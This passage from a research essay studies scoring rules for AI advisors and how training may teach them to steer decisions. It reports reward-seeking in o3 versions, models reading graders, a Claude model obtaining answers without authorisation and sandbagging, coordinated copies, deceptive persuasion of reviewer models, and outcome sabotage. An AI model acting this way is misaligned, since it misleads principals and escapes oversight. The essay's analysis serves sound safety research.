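The experiments mainly test whether a mixture of models can match a person more closely than any single model can. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, Collina and colleagues used a language model with a handwritten prompt to stand in for the human. They had a model rephrase that prompt 100 times to create imperfectly aligned advisors. They ran similar tests with average human film ratings and with real answers by people and language models to opinion surveys. In each case, the best mixture matched the human target substantially better than the best single model.

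A mixture can't fit worse than the best single model, because it can put all the weight on that model, so the informative result is the size of the improvement. The rephrased prompts also favour the method, since their errors are variations around one target and tend to cancel. Commercial models might share an interest, such as keeping users subscribed, that no mixture would remove. The survey data are better evidence on this point because the models weren't built as variations on the people they were compared with.

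Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one model. Each provider repeatedly switched to its best response to the others. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted and sometimes much better. The simulated game was small enough to compute its equilibria, so the simulation doesn't show whether real providers would behave this way.

Scores can give some protection against an interest that all the advisors share. Suppose that A and B both gain from action 2, and that an optimistic principal pays them $1,000 times the zero-sum log score. Both can report just under 0.25 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2. The principal then takes action 2 and both advisors earn zero. It can check only the forecasts for action 2, which are accurate. If one advisor reported the true 0.50 for action 1, it would win about $144 from the other on average but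 lose its gain from action 2. So both will keep lying only if action 2 is worth more than about $144 to each of them.

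## What changes when the advisors are trained models

The scoring theorems describe an advisor that works out which report will earn it the most and gives that one. A trained model may instead have only habits that scored well in training. A theorem about incentives therefore predicts the result of training only if the incentive is part of the training signal or the model has learned to pursue reward.

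### What the training signal rewards

Suppose the principal in the running example chooses partly at random, giving each action a chance proportional to e^(10 × its forecast). This is an example of a softmax rule. With honest forecasts of 0.50 and 0.25, the principal takes action 1 92% of the time. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the chances of the two actions, and s₁ and s₂ are the log scores the advisor expects when the principal takes each one, its overall expected score is φ₁s₁ + φ₂s₂. A small change in the forecasts changes this total by

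(φ₁ × change in s₁ + φ₂ × change in s₂) + (s₁ × change in φ₁ + s₂ × change in φ₂)

The first bracket rewards accuracy. The second rewards moving the principal towards the action that scores better.

When a developer trains a model on past decisions, the gradient (the direction of change that raises the score fastest) contains only the first bracket, because the model's reports can't change what the principal did. The model then scores best by forecasting honestly. The second bracket appears if the developer also differentiates through the principal's choice. At honest forecasts the first bracket is zero, while the second pushes the forecast for action 1 down and the forecast for action 2 up. Following the gradient in small steps leads to forecasts of about 0.06 and 0.35. The principal then takes the worse supplier 95% of the time, and the advisor's expected score has risen from −0.683 to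 −0.630.

Few developers would deliberately pass a gradient through a principal's decision, but ordinary reinforcement learning has the same effect if the principal acts on the model's forecasts during training. The developer samples a forecast, lets the principal act on it, and reinforces the forecast if it scores well. Forecasts that lead the principal to a predictable action tend to score well. By contrast, the GPT-OSS-120B forecasters described earlier trained on news events whose outcomes were already fixed, so they were not rewarded for steering.

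The way a developer compares forecasts also matters. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. This may not create the same incentives as a zero-sum score, despite the resemblance. Suppose a model produces two honest forecasts and two false ones that put action 1 at 0.20, and the principal acts on each of the four separately, taking the action with the higher forecast. The honest forecasts score −0.693 on average and the false ones −0.562, so training reinforces the false ones. If an optimistic principal instead makes one decision from all four forecasts and scores them on the same delivery, it takes action 1. The false forecasts then average −0.916, so training reinforces the honest ones.

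### How steering could arise anyway

Besides selection and competition, Hudson describes other ways a model could learn to steer the principal's choice even if no gradient passes through that choice. The model might learn to search by comparing the expected scores of possible forecasts. A model trained only on history might learn to maximise its score in general, then detect after deployment that its forecasts affect events. Future developers might also build powerful models without gradient-based training.

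Selection can quickly make steering common among models, even if nobody trained any model to steer. Suppose one model in 100 steers towards action 2, and each new generation copies the existing models in proportion to e^score. The steering models score 0.131 higher on average, so the ratio of steering to non-steering models grows by a factor of 1.14 per generation. The steering models are in the majority after 36 generations.

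Evolutionary biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, in which a trait spreads according to how strongly it is associated with reproductive success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, where probability shifts between a model's possible outputs. In language models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes. A trait can spread this way even if the reward doesn't target it. For example, if forecasts that steer the principal also sound alarmed, training will make the model sound alarmed more often.

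It is harder to detect how a model trained on past events has generalised, because a model that has learned to describe the world and one that has learned to score well give the same answers about those events. Their answers differ only when a forecast can affect what happens, which may not occur until a principal relies on the forecast.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the zero-sum score on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The principal had randomly generated preferences, believed the most favourable forecast for each action, and chose by a softmax rule. Hudson trained the forecasters on the log score and passed the gradient through the principal's choice, so that the forecasters would gain by steering it.

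The first experiment tested whether zero-sum scoring prevents steering. One group of models trained on their own score alone. In the "exact" version of zero-sum scoring, each model trained against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts and was held fixed in the gradient calculation. In the "dropout" version, described earlier, each model produced two different forecasts that were trained against each other. All the models used dropout, so the comparison isolated the effect of the zero-sum score.

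Models trained only on their own score became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered the principal towards actions that were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving at about the same point. With both zero-sum versions, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's results kept improving.

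The supplier example shows why steering reinforces itself. As the forecast for action 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.06, the advisor's expected score if the principal takes that action drops from −0.693 to about −1.44. This gives the advisor a much stronger incentive to steer the principal away from action 1. The principal also takes action 1 less often, so training has fewer chances to correct the forecast.

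The second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a third remedy, which was to block the gradient through the principal's choice. The exact version and the blocked gradient performed almost identically. The formula above explains why. Against an identical copy, the zero-sum score is zero for every action, so the second bracket disappears and only the reward for accuracy remains. (The copy has to be a fixed target. If the gradient passed through both sets of forecasts, the two effects would cancel and the model would learn nothing.)

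The dropout version removed steering faster, with higher accuracy and better results for the principal. Hudson suggests this was because the principal tried a wider range of actions. If so, the benefit comes from testing forecasts that would otherwise have gone untested.

The main findings survived several changes to the set-up:

- The principal averaged the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one.
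- It chose only among actions with above-median expected results.
- The Brier score replaced the log score.
- More than two forecasts competed.
- The models first trained on historical data.

The last check suggests that starting with an honest model gives little protection once training rewards steering. The experiments show that the zero-sum score can remove the incentive to steer from a training signal. They are weaker evidence about models that learn to steer by searching or by generalising, because Hudson built the incentive into the gradient.

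### What simple learners did in a decision market

In the urn experiments by Wang and Pfeiffer, each program sampled a forecast and adjusted itself according to the score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The training did not pass a gradient through the principal's choice.

With random choice and adjusted scores, the principal took the favourite urn 90% of the time. The experiments used 3, 5, 9 or 15 balls, with either one program per ball or a single program that saw them all. The single program needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the time the group needed to make accurate forecasts showed no such trend.

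The results were less predictable when the principal always chose the favourite. A single program usually learned to report honestly, even though it would have earned more by lying. In some runs it learned to understate the chance of drawing red from the urn it knew nothing about, but only after it had drawn a red ball from the other urn.

The colour mattered because a small lie can change the principal's choice after a red ball, but a blue ball requires a larger one. Suppose the current forecasts are 0.50 for urn 1 and 0.70 for urn 2, and the program draws from urn 1. A red ball raises its estimate for urn 1 to 0.67. If it then lowers the forecast for urn 2 to 0.66, the principal switches to urn 1 and the program expects to earn 0.057 for its correction. A blue ball lowers its estimate for urn 1 to 0.33, so it would have to cut the forecast for urn 2 below 0.33 to cause the switch. If it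 cut the forecast only to 0.50, the choice wouldn't change and the program would lose 0.082. A learner that improves by small steps therefore finds the first lie but not the second. A language model that can reason about the scoring rule could find either, so the honesty of these simple programs gives little reassurance about language models.

With three programs, the first learned to overstate both urns and earned most of the reward. The others corrected it, so the final forecasts were accurate. The first program had learned to forecast how likely each urn was to be good if the principal chose it. Suppose both urns start at 0.50 and a later program will draw one ball. If the ball is red, the principal takes that urn, which has a 0.67 chance of being good. If it is blue, the principal takes the other urn, which has a 0.50 chance. The chosen urn is good about 58% of the time, so a first program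 with no information can report 0.58 for both urns and expect to earn 0.014, provided that the later program isn't misled by the exaggeration. A principal that checked only its decisions would not notice that it was paying the first program for no information.

### Do models pursue the reward itself?

A model that tried to maximise its reward would behave much more like the advisor in the theorems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training.

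In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preference they followed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests.

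The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change. In another test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task:

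| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An open model trained to cheat on coding tests also became more responsive to the grader. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

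These results concern mainly coding, and the invented documents may have affected the models in other ways. The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

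More varied training may make a model more likely to work out what the grader wants. Training reinforces a habit that suits one kind of task only when that task comes up, while working out what the grader wants can help on every task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, even a very rare tendency to think about reward comes to dominate if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for identifying which parts of training make a trait more common. A developer could use this kind of analysis to check whether a new scoring scheme makes steering more or less common before relying on the scheme's theorem.

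A model might pursue things other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one case of a broader tendency to seek whatever gets a model selected. For an advisor, that could include weight. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to gain future influence. Their test can't tell the two apart, but the difference matters to a principal that uses weights, because the second kind of model might forecast honestly for a long time and then use its weight to change one important decision.

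How a principal should introduce a payment scheme depends on the kind of model. Announcing a new scoring rule may change the reports of a reward-seeking model, but only if the model believes the rule will determine its reward. If it believes graders favour confident answers, it may exaggerate even when the rule rewards truthful reports. The announcement may have no effect on a model that merely has habits from training, in which case the developer would have to train it under the new rule.

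A principal can't tell from good scores which kind of model it has. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence that they were right or behaving safely only in test-like situations. In some cases, their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut spread.

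### Copies that act together and mistakes they share

Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, as Hudson's theorem requires, but they may also coordinate. Both earn zero whenever their reports match, so if a copy expects the other to make the same choice it does, the payment gives it no reason to report truthfully.

Even a small outside interest could then decide the matter. In the earlier example of two advisors that both gain from action 2, each treated its rival's report as fixed, and would keep understating action 1 only if action 2 was worth more than about $144 to it. Suppose instead that an advisor expects its copy to reproduce its choice with probability c, and otherwise to be honest. The lie then pays if action 2 is worth more than

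$144 × (1 − c)/c

This is $16 if c is 0.9 and about $1.45 if c is 0.99. Hudson's training method doesn't reward such coordination, because it treats the copy as fixed, but a capable model might not reason that way after deployment. Adding an advisor from a different developer would help if it didn't share the copies' interest, since its honest report could get action 1 tested.

Copies also share honest mistakes. If both advisors wrongly put action 1 at 0.20, the principal takes action 2 and both earn zero. If the principal took action 1 instead, both would still earn zero, even though each forecast would score 0.223 below an accurate one. Training could then correct the mistake, because an advisor that improved on its copy's forecast would earn a positive score. But the payments alone would not reveal the mistake, so the principal should also record each advisor's own score.

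### Persuasion outside the forecast

A scoring rule applies to an advisor's forecasts, but a language model can also supply arguments, which may influence the principal without being scored. In the example with the commission, steering an optimistic principal towards action 2 costs the advisor an expected $131, because it has to submit a false forecast for that action. If the advisor could instead submit honest forecasts and use arguments to persuade the principal to take action 2, the cost would be zero.

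In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues measured how well language models can influence one another. In three of their five settings, one model asked a reviewer model to approve work that the reviewer had reason to reject: a plan that raised data-protection problems, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its planned method. In some runs, the researchers told the first model to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. In a fourth setting, two models negotiated a meeting time. When told to negotiate fairly, the first model got its preferred slot in only 2.7% of runs.

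| Instruction | Increase in approvals, percentage points | Got its preferred meeting slot | Negotiation ended with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

When models were told to persuade, 57% of their conversations in the three review settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of ordinary conversations, even though the instructions forbade fabrication. The reviewers dealt with threats better than with lies. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. A principal that tested its advisors only for obvious pressure could therefore miss false claims, which are the greater danger.

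In the fifth setting, two models did research together, and one had a hidden aim of sending the other in an unproductive direction. With the hidden aim, the share of runs in which the other model changed course rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both parts, the increase was more than 62 points, so using the same model on both sides gave no protection.

These experiments measure what models can do when told to exert influence, not how often they would try it unprompted. Some of the increase in the review experiments occurred because the influencing model had several chances to win approval, whereas ordinary runs ended at the first decision.

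Zero-sum scoring gives advisors a further reason to persuade one another, because each profits from its rivals' mistakes. Suppose A honestly puts action 1 at 0.50 but talks B into reporting 0.30. An optimistic principal takes action 1, and A expects to win $87 from B. If the principal had scored the advisors separately, A would have gained nothing by misleading B. Keeping the advisors apart until they submit their forecasts removes this opportunity but also rules out the rounds of public forecasts that might help them pool their knowledge.

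The principal could let a program apply the decision rule to the forecasts alone, but if a person makes the decision, the number of advisors and how much they agree may matter as much as what they report. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which 348 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers' incomes, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. They made an initial prediction, saw advice from AI systems and then made a final one. In the main study, 260 participants had one, three or five advisors. Each advisor was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

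Three advisors helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisors did not improve accuracy further, and the number of advisors made no significant difference on the reoffending task. If the advisors' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisors and 84% with five. Accuracy may have fallen short of this because the advisors shared errors, because people were reluctant to follow the majority, or both.

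Agreement among the advisors encouraged people to rely on them too much, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement caused confusion. The lone dissenter's effect is encouraging for Hudson's scheme, which depends on one honest rival being able to challenge a false forecast, but it also gives a firm that runs several advisors a reason to make them agree. The advisors in this study had no stake in the decision and weren't trying to persuade anyone, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a coordinated group that was trying to persuade them.

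### Changing the outcome to fit the forecast

An advisor that can act in the world can also be right by making its own forecast come true. Suppose advisor A has access to the principal's email and could delay a delivery by sending the supplier a wrong address. The principal has chosen the first supplier, both advisors know that this supplier has a 0.50 chance of delivering on time, and the payment is $1,000 times the zero-sum Brier score. If A reports 0 and then makes the delivery late, it wins $250 from a rival that honestly reports 0.50. A could earn the same by reporting 1 and making sure the delivery was on time, but causing a delay is usually easier.

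*Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) addresses this problem. One remedy is to give advisors a stake in success. If the principal adds a $500 bonus for on-time delivery, A gives up an expected $250 by causing a delay, which is as much as it would gain. With a larger bonus, A would expect to lose money by causing a delay. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so the score is still strictly proper.

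The cost rises with the number of advisors, because each one that could interfere needs its own bonus. If two advisors each receive $500 when a delivery is on time, and the chance of that is even, the principal expects to pay $500 in total. The principal can't recover this money by keeping the advisors' total pay fixed, because if one advisor's pay rose when the delivery succeeded, another's would have to fall, giving that advisor a reason to want failure. To set the bonuses, the principal must also specify how good each outcome is, which Hudson's scheme was meant to avoid.

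A bonus does not protect against an advisor that tampers with the score or finds the answers in advance. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also found that versions of o3 looked for and read the grading program in up to a third of runs on some tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* includes models that learned to alter an exposed score. The principal must therefore prevent the advisors from accessing the delivery records and the scoring program.
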